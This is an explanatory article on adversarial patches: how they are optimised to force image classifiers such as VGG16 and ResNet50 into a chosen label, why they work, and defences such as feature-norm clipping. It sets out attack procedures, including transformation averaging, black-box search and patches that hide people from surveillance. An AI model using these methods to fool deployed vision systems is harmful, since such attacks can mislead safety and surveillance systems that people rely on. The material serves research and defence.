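# Adversarial patches as a tool for probing what image classifiers respond to

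## What is an adversarial patch, and why study a classifier with one?

An adversarial patch is a small image that makes an image classifier output a category chosen in advance whenever the patch appears in a photograph. An image classifier is a program that assigns each photograph to one category from a fixed list. An optimisation procedure creates the patch, using the classifier as a guide. Tom Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google presented the method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). In the paper's opening demonstration, they photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a widely used classifier, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. They then laid a patch printed as a sticker on the table and took another photograph. VGG16 classified this one as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view and there was no toaster on the table.

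Brown and colleagues presented the sticker as an attack. Someone can make such a patch without knowing the scene where it will end up, and could post it online for strangers to print. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) later argued in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that people can also use patches to learn something about what a classifier has learned, because the optimiser searches for whatever pattern changes the classifier's output most.

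### What an image classifier computes

VGG16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel, so its input is a list of 150,528 numbers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes the design, a stack of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with about 138 million adjustable weights in all. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, here three positions wide and three high, and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Because each layer works on the output of the one before, filters in later layers respond to larger patterns. A feature, as the field mostly uses the word, is any pattern in the input that the network responds to and uses in scoring classes. It might be a wheel, a texture like fur, or something no language has a word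 for.

The last layer produces 1,000 raw scores, one for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all the classes. The "confidence" in the banana photograph is a probability of this kind. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the classes compete, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, point out a consequence that matters for reading patches: the probability of a class can go up because its own logit rose or because the logits of other classes fell.

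The formula also lets us roughly estimate how strong the sticker was. Before it was added, the classifier gave "banana" 97% and "toaster" at most 3%. Afterwards, it gave "toaster" 99% and "banana" at most 1%. The odds of "toaster" against "banana" therefore grew by a factor of at least about 3,200, which means the gap between the two logits shifted by at least 8.

The 1,000 classes come from the ImageNet challenge, for years the standard test of image recognition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label them by hand. In the classification task, each image has exactly one correct label, however many things are in it. A network trained on this data can only divide its confidence among the 1,000 classes, so it cannot output "a banana,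 with an odd sticker beside it".

VGG16 is a convolutional network, as were nearly all good image classifiers for a long time. The main alternative is the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from language processing. It cuts the image into square tiles, so that a 224-by-224 image yields 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. Self-attention then lets the representation of each tile draw on every other tile from the first layer onward. In a convolutional network, each filter takes input from only a small neighbourhood, so information from opposite corners of the image is combined only in later layers. The paper calls its tiles "patches", but they are part of how the network processes every image and are unrelated to adversarial patches.

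One more piece of machinery is needed, the gradient with respect to the input. Take any one of the 150,528 numbers in the image and ask how much the toaster logit would change if that number rose very slightly while all the others stayed put. The list of answers for all the numbers is the gradient of the toaster logit with respect to the image. Simonyan and colleagues obtain it in a single backward pass through the network, with the same algorithm that trains the network in the first place. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Near a given image $I_0$ the logit behaves approximately like a weighted sum of the pixel values,

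$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b,$$

with the gradient $w$ supplying the weights. The approximation holds only close to $I_0$, so anyone who wants to push a logit a long way has to take a small step, compute the gradient again and take another. Someone making a patch does this for the pixels inside the patch and leaves the rest of the scene alone.

Computing this gradient directly requires the network's weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, defines white-box access as complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, and black-box access as the ability to observe only its outputs. White-box access is often unrealistic for an attacker, but researchers examining their own classifier normally have it.

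The sticker is also targeted and universal. Targeted means that its makers chose a specific wrong answer beforehand (the target class, "toaster"), rather than accepting any wrong answer, as in a non-targeted attack. Universal means that it works on any source image, which is the picture the patch is placed in. In practice, this means a high average success rate, and Brown and colleagues found that the rate depends heavily on how much of the image the patch covers. They made the sticker by white-box optimisation against five ImageNet networks at once, including VGG16, so it is evidence about something those five networks have in common, and only indirectly about VGG16 by itself.

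### How a patch differs from a faint perturbation

Adversarial patches came four years after the better-known discovery that a tiny change to an image can change the label a network gives it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and, for each image $x$, looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign a different, chosen label $l$ to $x + r$. The changes they found were so slight that people could hardly tell the two images apart. In one set of examples, they got a network to classify a variety of pictures as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*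 (2026) starts from the same puzzle of two pictures that look identical to the human eye but get different labels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for how so small a change can have such a large effect, using only the weighted sum above. Suppose each of the $n$ input numbers can move by at most $\epsilon$, and each moves that far in whichever direction raises the score. If the weights have average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With 150,528 input numbers and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the value in the paper's best-known example, the score rises by about 1,050 times the average weight. On this account, the effect is the sum of many tiny changes, and no particular part of the picture is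 responsible for it.

That is convenient for an attacker, but it makes learning about the network harder, because the perturbation has no object or region to point at and is fitted to one image.

An adversarial patch can contain any pixel values, but it covers only a small area of the image. The patches that Casper and colleagues tested by default covered one sixteenth of the image, which in a 224-by-224 picture would be a square 56 pixels on a side. Anybody can see the patch. The rest of the photograph is unchanged, so any change in the classifier's output must come from the patched area or from how the patch combines with what surrounds it.

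In 2017, Brown and colleagues combined visibility, locality and reuse in one object. Each property had already appeared in some form in three earlier kinds of attack, all of which they mention. Universal perturbations could be reused across images but changed every pixel. Spectacle frames that fooled face recognition were visible and local, but were custom-made for one wearer's face. A third attack altered a single pixel in images 32 pixels wide, but it had to be worked out separately for each image and could not control which wrong answer the classifier gave.

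Patches are useful in experiments because they can be reused. An experimenter can hold the patch constant and vary the scene, which is not possible with a perturbation fitted to a single photograph. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), for example, pastes ten ready-made patches, each at three sizes, at every second pixel position on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

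### What a working patch is evidence for

When the same small patch makes a classifier output "toaster" in hundreds of scenes that have nothing else relevant in common, we can infer that the patch contains something the network treats as evidence for "toaster". Casper and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a patch's success suggests the network associates the feature with the target class in the context of a source image. This qualification matters most for class-universal patches, which are optimised on images of a single class and may not work on images of other classes.

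Casper and colleagues take their inspiration from the ringlet butterfly, which has eyespots on its wings that stun its predators. The eyespots work on many different observers, against different backgrounds and in different viewing conditions, and are easy for a person to describe. A biologist who watches predators react learns that something about the eyespots affects the predator's visual system, but not exactly what. Casper and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Stevens and Ruxton titled *Do animal eyespots really mimic eyes?* Biologists can see that the marks work and still disagree about why. Similarly, we can see that a patch affects a classifier without knowing why, and it helps to divide this problem into separate questions.

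Looking like the target to a person is evidently not enough to make a patch work at the size tested. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster as their control, and it did poorly next to the optimised toaster patches. Casper and colleagues ran a similar comparison over many classes on a different network, ResNet50. When they pasted ordinary photographs of the target class into other images as patches, the average probability of the target class was 0.0024, barely above the 0.001 that each class would get if the network spread its confidence evenly. An optimised patch may contain some part of a toaster's appearance in exaggerated form, or a texture, or a combination of colours. Softmax also allows a patch to work partly by lowering the logits of the other classes, in which case "evidence for toaster" would be a loose description of what the pattern does.

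People sometimes cannot recognise what a classifier responds to, even when it is known exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one of the simplest possible classifiers, a single weighted sum, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits. The most damaging perturbation for such a model can be calculated exactly from the signs of its weights, and applying it raised the error rate to 99%. Yet when printed as an image, the perturbation did not look to a human observer as if it had anything to do with 3s and 7s. This was a faint perturbation and not a patch, but patches whose pixels the optimiser sets directly often have the same problem. Casper and colleagues describe one, made to cause a classifier to mistake bees for flies, as full of high-frequency patterns and without coherent objects. They try to avoid this problem by using an image generator to produce "feature-level"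 patches. Even when a person can name what a patch shows, the classifier may be responding to something else in it. Casper and colleagues raise this worry about their own patches, asking whether they succeed through their interpretable qualities or through "hidden motifs".

An optimiser can produce images that no camera would, so a patch might reveal a real response that plays no part in how a classifier handles photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on naturally occurring data but are exposed as a façade at points that such data almost never reach. If patches lie at such points, the responses they reveal may not matter for ordinary images. A rival hypothesis, which *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists among several current ones, is that networks learn features that are highly predictive on the training set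 but too brittle and incomprehensible for people. If so, a pattern that looks like noise could contribute a good deal to classifying everyday pictures. Researchers developed both hypotheses to explain faint perturbations, and *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* finds no consensus on them, so neither can be assumed to hold for patches.

The answers can vary independently. A pattern may matter to how the network classifies real photographs or be irrelevant to them, whether or not it is easy to name. In some cases, all the answers seem favourable. When Casper and colleagues optimised patches for the class "barbershop", stripes like those of a barber's pole appeared, which are easy to describe and are what one would hope a network had learned from photographs of barbershops. When they did the same for "bikini", a particular type of skin appeared. This is just as easy to describe, but the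 network's owner would want to know if the network also relies on it in ordinary photographs.

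## How is a patch optimised to control the classifier's answer?

To make a patch, Brown and colleagues define a number that measures how well it works, then adjust the colours of its pixels to raise that number. The number is the log-probability that the classifier gives the target class, averaged over many scenes and many ways of placing the patch in them. Written as a formula, the score of a patch $p$ is

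$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log P_{\hat{y}}\big(A(p, x, l, t)\big)\right]$$

and the optimiser looks for the patch with the highest score. Here $\hat{y}$ is the target class ("toaster", say), $P_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability that the classifier gives it, $x$ is a source image from a training set $X$, $t$ is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size from a range $T$, and $l$ is one of the possible locations $L$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all these random choices. $A(p, x, l, t)$ is the patch application operator. It transforms the patch $p$ as $t$ specifies and then puts it into the image $x$ at location $l$, covering whatever was there. The result is an ordinary image, and the classifier processes it like any other.

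Maximising the average log-probability, rather than the average probability, favours patches that work at least moderately well in every scene, because the logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near zero. Suppose patch A gives "toaster" a probability of 50% in every scene, while patch B gives it 99% in four scenes out of five and 0.1% in the fifth. Patch B has the higher average probability, 79% against 50%, but patch A scores better because its average log-probability is −0.69, against −1.39 for patch B.

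Under the softmax formula, the derivative of $\log P_{\hat{y}}$ is $1 - P_{\hat{y}}$ with respect to the target logit, and $-P_k$ with respect to the logit of any other class $k$. Each step therefore tends to raise the toaster logit and lower the others, especially those of the classes the network currently favours. In a scene where "toaster" already has a probability of 99%, these derivatives are close to zero, so most of the adjustment comes from scenes where the patch still fails.

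Athalye and colleagues earlier introduced this kind of averaging as "expectation over transformation". They used it to design objects for 3D printing that networks misclassify at different orientations and sizes, including a turtle classified as "rifle". Their method required the altered object to stay close, on average, to the original. Brown and colleagues dropped that limit, so a patch's pixels can take any colour, and they also averaged over backgrounds.

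### One training step

Brown, Mané and colleagues, in *Code from Adversarial Patch*, start from a uniform grey square, 299 pixels on a side. To optimise a patch on a single network, they repeat a short cycle 500 times:

1. Draw a batch of source images at random.
2. For each image, draw a rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, a width between a tenth of the image's width and all of it, and a location where the patch still fits. Transform the patch accordingly and insert it.
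3. Run the network on the finished pictures and compute the loss, which is the average log-probability of the target class with its sign reversed.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the patch.
5. Change the patch a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Clip the colours, so that any value that has gone past black or full brightness returns to the limit.

The released code clips each picture while assembling it and clips the patch when it outputs the result, whereas *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) clips the patch itself after every update.

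The fourth step works because inserting the patch is a differentiable operation, as Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, point out. Each pixel of the rotated and shrunken patch is a weighted mix of pixels in the upright original, so the gradient can pass back through the rotation and the shrinking to the original. For a batch of $|B|$ images and a step size $\alpha$, the update is

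$$p \leftarrow p + \frac{\alpha}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_p \log P_{\hat{y}}\big(A(p, x_i, l_i, t_i)\big)$$

Every picture in the batch contributes its own gradient. If the gradients from half the pictures would make a pixel redder and the rest would make it less red by the same amount, the pixel doesn't change.

Optimising a toaster patch doesn't require a picture of a toaster, because the training images serve as backgrounds. The BBC wrongly reported in *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech* that the team had produced the patterns "by sampling hundreds of photographs of the appliance". In a later version of the experiment, *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) used 999 training images, one from every ImageNet class except the target, so whatever the finished patches had in common with the target class must have come through the network's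 gradients.

The operator also needs a mask, which is a grid of ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. If $M$ is the mask after the random transformation and $p'$ is the transformed patch, the finished picture is

$$M \odot p' + (1 - M) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask keeps the optimiser from changing the rest of the scene, and it gives the patch its shape. In the released code this is a circle.

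Some patch makers add a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} |p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j}| + |p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j}|$$

A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. A total-variation penalty therefore favours the smoother of two patterns that work equally well. Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024), in *BB-Patch*, mention two earlier projects that used this penalty, one against face recognition and one that hid people from a surveillance system. The surveillance project combined it with a penalty on colours that printers cannot reproduce. The released toaster code has no total-variation term. Broad smooth areas in a patch may come from the penalty, so anyone reading a patch for clues about a network needs to know whether its maker used one.

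Optimising on several networks is another kind of averaging. Brown and colleagues optimised their ensemble patch over 1,000 rounds, updating it once on each of the five networks in every round. A change that helps on one network but does equal harm on another is undone within the round, so the changes that accumulate are those that help on most of the networks. *ImageNet-Patch* presents a set of ready-made patches for testing classifiers. These were also optimised on an ensemble with random transformations, and the paper reports that they worked on networks outside the ensemble.

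### How the training conditions shape the patch

A very small example shows how much depends on the random conditions. Take an image of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a classifier whose target logit is a weighted sum with weights 3, −1, 2 and 0:

$$S = 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 + 0x_4$$

The patch is a single pixel of brightness $v$ that replaces one of the image's four pixels. If the experimenter always puts it at the second pixel, which has weight −1, it contributes $-v$ to the logit, so the best patch is black ($v = 0$). If the location is random, with equal chances for all four pixels, the average weight is (3 − 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. The average contribution is then $v$, so the best patch is white.

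Both patches are correct solutions for the same classifier. Brightness raises the target class's score at the first and third pixels, lowers it at the second, and makes no difference at the fourth. A white patch therefore does worse than a black one at the second pixel, but it does best on average over the four positions. Someone who saw only the white patch might conclude that the classifier treats brightness as evidence for the target class at every position, because the average hides the negative weight at the second pixel.

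In a real network, the gradient at one pixel depends on the rest of the picture, so the choice of scenes matters in the same way as the choice of positions. A pattern that raises the toaster logit in kitchens but lowers it on beaches may never appear in a patch optimised on both, though it could well dominate one optimised on kitchens alone. A patch therefore shows features that work under the conditions it was trained on, and the network may still respond to a pattern missing from the patch in some narrower set of conditions.

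Brown and colleagues print a copy of the toaster sticker at the end of their paper and advise readers to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, which nearly matches the 22.5-degree rotation limit in their training code. The patch's size varies much more during training, from less than 1% of the image's area to about 79%. Because the code draws the width uniformly, the patch is usually fairly large, covering more than a tenth of the image in roughly seven draws out of ten.

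Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, varied these ranges. They used one network, ResNet50, with 100 randomly chosen target classes, and tested each patch on 512 images under the full range of conditions, including conditions left out of its training. Patches trained on a wider range of angles did better on average across all angles but worse at their best angle. They suggest that, much as in the four-pixel example, different parts of the patch compete at any one angle, and averaging over many angles weakens the parts that work very well only at a few.

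Patches optimised at a large size were more likely to work when shrunk than patches optimised at a small size were when enlarged. Fendley and colleagues think optimising at a large size makes the patch depend less on single pixels and more on patterns that survive shrinking.

One study compared three rules for placing the patch during training: at random, over the region a saliency map marked as most important for the classification, or over the region it marked as least important. Patches generally did best when testing used the same placement rule as training. Covering the most important region gave a slight advantage that was not statistically significant, and random placement in both training and testing did nearly as well. Success also depended strongly on the target class, so a result for toasters may not hold for other objects.

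### The 2017 experiment

Brown and colleagues tested their toaster patches on Inception-v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19, all trained on ImageNet. They compared three ways of making a patch. For the single-model attack, they optimised and tested the patch on the same network. For the ensemble attack, they optimised one patch on all five networks and averaged its success over the five. For the held-out-model attack, they optimised the patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth (VGG19 in the released code). As a control, they inserted a photograph of a real toaster.

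Each patch size was tested on 400 random test images, with the patch at a random location in each. The success rate is the share of these images for which the classifier answered "toaster". The sizes in the code run from 1% to 50% of the image's area. With 400 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the curves can reliably show large differences but not small ones.

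Larger patches succeeded more often, and Brown and colleagues had very high success rates with the single-model and ensemble patches at about 10% of the image. The BBC also put the threshold for consistent success at about 10%. A circle of that area is about 36% as wide as the picture, or 80 pixels across in a 224-pixel image. Fendley and colleagues later saw a strong drop in success when the side of a patch fell below 30% of the image's side, which for a square is 9% of the area. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tested patches from 8 by 8 to 128 by 128 pixels on a ResNet and found that the rate of target-class answers rose steadily, reaching nearly 100% from 64 by 64 pixels upwards. In a 224-pixel image, that would be about 8% of the area. A generative network made those patches by a different procedure, so the agreement with the earlier results is only rough.

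Even at larger sizes, the photograph of a real toaster did much worse than the optimised patches. This is the most informative comparison in the experiment because the photograph was inserted in the same way as the patches and differed only in what it showed. It rules out the idea that any recognisable toaster of that size would have taken over the classification. However, the comparison covers only one class and one photograph, and a different toaster might have done better. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* repeated the comparison over ten randomly chosen target classes, again using a pasted image of the target class as the control. Both the 2017 method and the paper's own, which produces the patch with a neural network, outperformed the pasted image.

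Brown and colleagues also tried to disguise their patches. During training they penalised the squared distance between the patch and a tie-dye pattern, and used a mask in the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patches no longer looked like toasters but kept much of their effect on the classifier, particularly at larger sizes. Quite different-looking patches can therefore satisfy the same objective, and the constraints partly determine which one the optimisation produces.

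All these tests used a digitally inserted patch. For the photograph with the banana, Brown and colleagues printed the patch on an ordinary colour printer. They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, an image-recognition app whose network they had not used in training. It worked to some extent, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not optimised the patch for printing. Since both the network and the medium had changed, the test cannot show which one limited the patch. It also leaves open whether success on an unfamiliar network is evidence of shared features.

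### What later work changed

Several later methods need no access to the network's weights. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search. It makes a random change to the current patch, runs the network, and keeps the change only if the loss goes down. The changes start large and shrink as the search goes on. Universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, made a VGG network output the target class 70.8% of the time. Patches made by gradient steps on a substitute network and then transferred to the VGG network succeeded only 3.3% of the time. At this size, optimising on the attacked network itself evidently helps a great deal, even without its gradients.

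Kumar and colleagues instead estimate the gradient by adding a small random pattern to the patch and measuring how much the loss changes, which gives an approximate slope in that direction. As before, they average over random transformations. On ImageNet, their patch reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 68% to 34%. This drop includes every wrong answer, whatever the class, and some of the errors may come from the patch covering part of the object, so it is weaker evidence about a particular class than the toaster experiment.

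Other methods limit the patterns that a search can find. In *PatchAttack* (2020), a program that learns by trial and error chooses a position in the image, selects a texture for the target class from a ready-made dictionary, and cuts the patch out of that texture. Targeted attacks needed less than 10% of the image on average. A successful patch shows that a piece of texture can be enough to make the classifier answer with the target class, but not whether a shape would have worked better, since the dictionary contains only textures.

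*REAP* (Hingun, 2023) makes the simulated conditions more realistic, using a test set of more than 14,000 traffic signs in real images. Each sign has its own geometric and lighting transformations, so that a digital patch looks roughly as a printed one would. Success in simpler digital simulations did not predict success under these conditions. This is a problem mainly for attackers, because a researcher studying how a network responds to digital images can use a patch that would fail on a street, provided they limit their conclusions to the conditions tested.

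Earlier methods average over patch locations, but Dutta and Zhang, who want their patches to be invisible to people, choose a location for each image. They map how much each region contributes to the correct class and how easily a person would notice a change there. They divide the contribution values by the visibility values, add up the results inside every possible window, and place the patch in the window with the highest total. The optimisation then starts from the pixels already there and stops early if the target class reaches a chosen confidence. Because the patch is fitted to one scene and one position, like the black pixel in the four-pixel example, there is little reason to expect the same response elsewhere.

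Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, also fix the location, placing between one and four patches in the corners of an image, each covering 1% to 4% of it. They train the patches using the procedure from LaVAN, an earlier attack by Karmon and colleagues, which raises the logit of the target class and lowers the logit of the class the network would otherwise report. The gradient of this objective with respect to the logits does not shrink as the target's probability approaches one, whereas the gradient of the log-probability does. According to Khanal and colleagues, LaVAN patches can produce the target class while covering as little as 2% of the image, in a region that matters little to the original classification.

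## Why can a small patch outweigh the rest of the image?

Brown and colleagues suggested that a network has to learn to detect the most "salient" item in the frame because each training photograph has only one correct label. They argued that a patch works by being much more salient to the network than any real object. Object detectors report every object they find, along with its position, so they don't have to choose one item. Brown and colleagues therefore expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster and to treat the rest of the picture as it would without the patch.

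To test this idea, we need to define "salient" as something measurable inside the network. If it only means that the patch determines the label, the hypothesis restates the result. "Salient" could mean that the output is especially sensitive to the patch's pixels, or that the patch produces unusually large responses. Experiments on these two definitions have given different answers.

### Small patches away from the main object

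In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used patches of 42 by 42 pixels in photographs of 299 by 299, covering about 2% of the image. They attacked a single network, Inception-v3, and placed most patches near the corners, where they were unlikely to cover the main object. A patch that succeeds there can't be working by hiding the object.

They first optimised a separate patch for each combination of photograph, target class and position, and let its pixel values go outside the range from black to full brightness. Either 75% or 79% of these patches (the paper gives both figures) produced the target class with at least 90% confidence. But moving a patch by a single pixel was enough to bring back the original class with high confidence, so these patches reveal little about what the network responds to in general.

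Karmon and colleagues made universal patches for 14 target classes and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. With ordinary pixel values, the classifier ranked the target class first in 74.1% of cases. They also tested patches with unrestricted values, which can exceed anything a photograph could contain, and compared this to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. The target class then ranked first in 89% of cases, so the extra strength evidently helped.

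The contents of the scene affected how well a patch worked, though they should hardly matter if a patch were more salient than any real object. The baseball patch gave "baseball" an average score of 0.98 on photographs of bananas and only 0.50 on photographs of hatchets. On photographs of academic gowns, none of the other 13 patches averaged more than 0.02. Each average probably rests on two or three photographs, since there were 40 source classes, but the differences are large. The target class mattered too, as the volcano patch averaged just 0.06 on bananas. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a class with a global structure, like a volcano, is harder to convey in a small area than one with a local structure, like a baseball.

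To examine the network's sensitivity, they also took a photograph that it misclassified because of a patch and adjusted all the pixels in small gradient steps until the network gave the original class again. Adding up the changes at each pixel produces a map of where the repair took place. For a killer whale classified as a baseball, many of the changes were inside the patch, but many were on the whale's body. For a sports car classified as an iPod with 98% confidence, almost all the changes were outside the patch.

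Karmon and colleagues made such maps for 28 patches on 100 photographs each and found the 42-pixel window with the largest total change in each map. This window overlapped the patch in 5.4% of cases when the patch had ordinary pixel values, and in 0.15% when its values were unrestricted. A randomly placed window would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so the first figure is only twice the chance rate and the second is far below it.

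They conclude that the patch is often not particularly salient to the network, contrary to what Brown and colleagues had suggested. This is right if salience means sensitivity, but the effect of slightly changing a pixel can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributes now. Changes anywhere in the picture can also correct the error by raising the original class's score, and 98% of the pixels lie outside the patch. Many tiny changes there may be enough to restore the correct answer, just as many tiny changes are enough to cause an error when a faint perturbation is added to an image. Since the patch must have caused the error, the maps show that a gradient can fail to locate the cause, even when nobody has designed the patch to avoid detection.

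Neither paper tests the part of the hypothesis about labels. That would require comparing networks trained with one label per image to networks trained with several.

### What averaging allows

The last layers of many convolutional networks suggest a more mechanical explanation. By the end of its convolutional layers, ResNet50 has reduced a 224-by-224 photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of numbers recording how strongly the filters responded in that part of the image. The network averages the 49 vectors (this is average pooling) and calculates each logit as a weighted sum of the result. Because both steps are linear, we can also calculate the weighted sum in each cell first and average afterwards:

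$$S_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} w_c \cdot f_i + b_c$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector in cell $i$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the network's learned weights and constant for class $c$. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses the term local logit for $w_c \cdot f_i$, the evidence that cell $i$ contributes for class $c$.

Suppose a patch covers one sixteenth of the photograph, or about 3 of the 49 cells. Suppose each of the other 46 cells adds 10 to the true class and nothing to the target class, for a total of 460. For the target class to win, the three patch cells must add more than 460 to it, or about 153 each.

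A cell covered by the patch can contribute over 15 times as much as any other cell, because averaging gives every cell the same weight without limiting how large its contribution can be. If the network instead counted how many cells favoured each class, the patch would lose by 46 to 3, however strong it was.

The example is simplified, and more realistic assumptions mostly lower the figure of 153. The patch cells can lower the true class as well as raise the target class, and then a change of 77 in each direction is enough. The other cells also rarely agree. Xiang and colleagues found that on unaltered ImageNet photographs, the highest local logit was for a wrong class in 59.9% of ResNet50's cells. If only 18 of the 46 cells supported the true class, the patch cells would need only 60 each.

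The largest simplification is that the patch affects only the cells it covers. In ResNet50, a cell's receptive field (the part of the input image that can influence it) is 483 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole photograph, so a patch can in principle affect every cell. If it controlled 12 cells and the other 37 still added 10 each to the true class, each of the 12 would need to add only about 31 to the target class.

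### How large the responses are

Xiang and colleagues tested ResNet50 with a patch covering 3% of the image. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the patch made the network's final answer wrong in 99.9% of cases and raised the share of grid cells whose top class was wrong from 59.9% to 84.4%. On ImageNette, an easier set with ten of the ImageNet classes, 99.1% of final answers were wrong, and the share of wrong cells rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. On a 7-by-7 grid, these increases amount to about 12 more wrong cells for ImageNet and 20 for ImageNette, although the patch is only large enough to cover one or two.

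On ImageNette, more than 40% of the cells still favoured the correct class, but the final answer was almost always wrong. Xiang and colleagues found that the patches tended to create extremely large local logits for the wrong class, which helps explain this result.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, measured the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. They placed patches made with the LaVAN method, covering 5% of the image, at random positions in ImageNet photographs, and compared the largest change the patch caused in any cell with the average vector length in the unpatched photograph. In ResNet50's final grid, the largest change was about 3.4 times that average.

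They also estimated how large this ratio must be for a patch to succeed. They assumed the best case for the patch, in which it changes each vector in exactly the direction that favours the target class over the true class, and accounted for how its influence fades with distance. Under these assumptions the ratio must be at least 2.2, and it was at least that high in 99.2% of the photographs tested.

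Both figures are far below the ratio of 15 in the hypothetical example, mainly because a patch also influences cells it doesn't cover. On a 7-by-7 grid, the estimate of 2.2 corresponds to the total effect of about 16 cells at full strength, which roughly matches the 12 to 20 extra wrong cells in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. The influence is still concentrated around the patch because, although each cell has a very wide receptive field, the pixels near the centre of that field matter far more than the rest.

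The effect also grows as the signal passes through the network. Yu and colleagues measured the ratio at the end of four successive stages of ResNet50, and it averaged 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39. In the early layers, the change at the patch is about as large as an ordinary feature vector, and later layers amplify it.

### What happens when the responses are capped

To limit these responses, Yu and colleagues add a step between the blocks of the network. It calculates the average length of the vectors in the grid and shortens any vector longer than a chosen multiple of that average to that limit. With a limit of twice the average, for example, a vector of length 34 in a grid with an average length of 10 would shrink to 20. The vector keeps its direction, so the features in that cell become weaker but their mixture stays the same. They report that this significantly improved accuracy under patch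 attacks on several networks, even when the attacker knew about the defence, and that accuracy on clean images remained satisfactory. This is good evidence that patches depend on the strength of features, because a patch that worked only through the kind of feature it contains should lose little of its effect when the vectors are shortened.

Natural photographs seem to need much weaker local responses to be classified correctly. When Xiang and colleagues restricted ResNet50's local logits to between 0 and 5, its accuracy on clean ImageNette photographs fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%, so it could evidently classify them using many moderate responses. Telling ImageNette's ten classes apart is easy, though, and a network that has to distinguish 1,000 may depend more on strong local evidence.

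*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that the strongest internal responses lie at the patch. Its method breaks a network's internal activity down into recurring patterns, or "concepts", and ranks them by their influence on each class. It then finds where in an image the predicted class's two most influential concepts are most active and blurs the top 5% of pixels for each. Blurring these pixels restored the correct answer for 94% to 96% of the ImageNette photographs that ResNet50 had misclassified because of a patch. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 99.8% to 97.9%.

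The procedure received no information about the patch's size or position, so the strongest activity was probably on or near the patch. By contrast, the gradient maps in *LaVAN* mostly highlighted other areas, although the two experiments used different networks and patches. Mehrotra and colleagues did not test patches designed to evade their method, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it might be able to manipulate the concepts.

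Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, saw something similar in networks that match pictures of the same person. In their example activation maps, nearly all the activity is at the patch, with little across the rest of the face. An optimised patch cut a standard score for retrieving the right person from 90% to 0.4%, while a random patch cut it only to 75%, so covering part of the picture explains little of the drop.

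### Networks that look at small regions

Another way to limit a patch is to reduce the number of cells it can reach. BagNet, a variant of ResNet50, replaces some of the usual filters with smaller ones, so that each cell depends on only a small square of the image. Its designers wanted to make classification easier to interpret, and Xiang and colleagues used it as the basis of a defence against patches.

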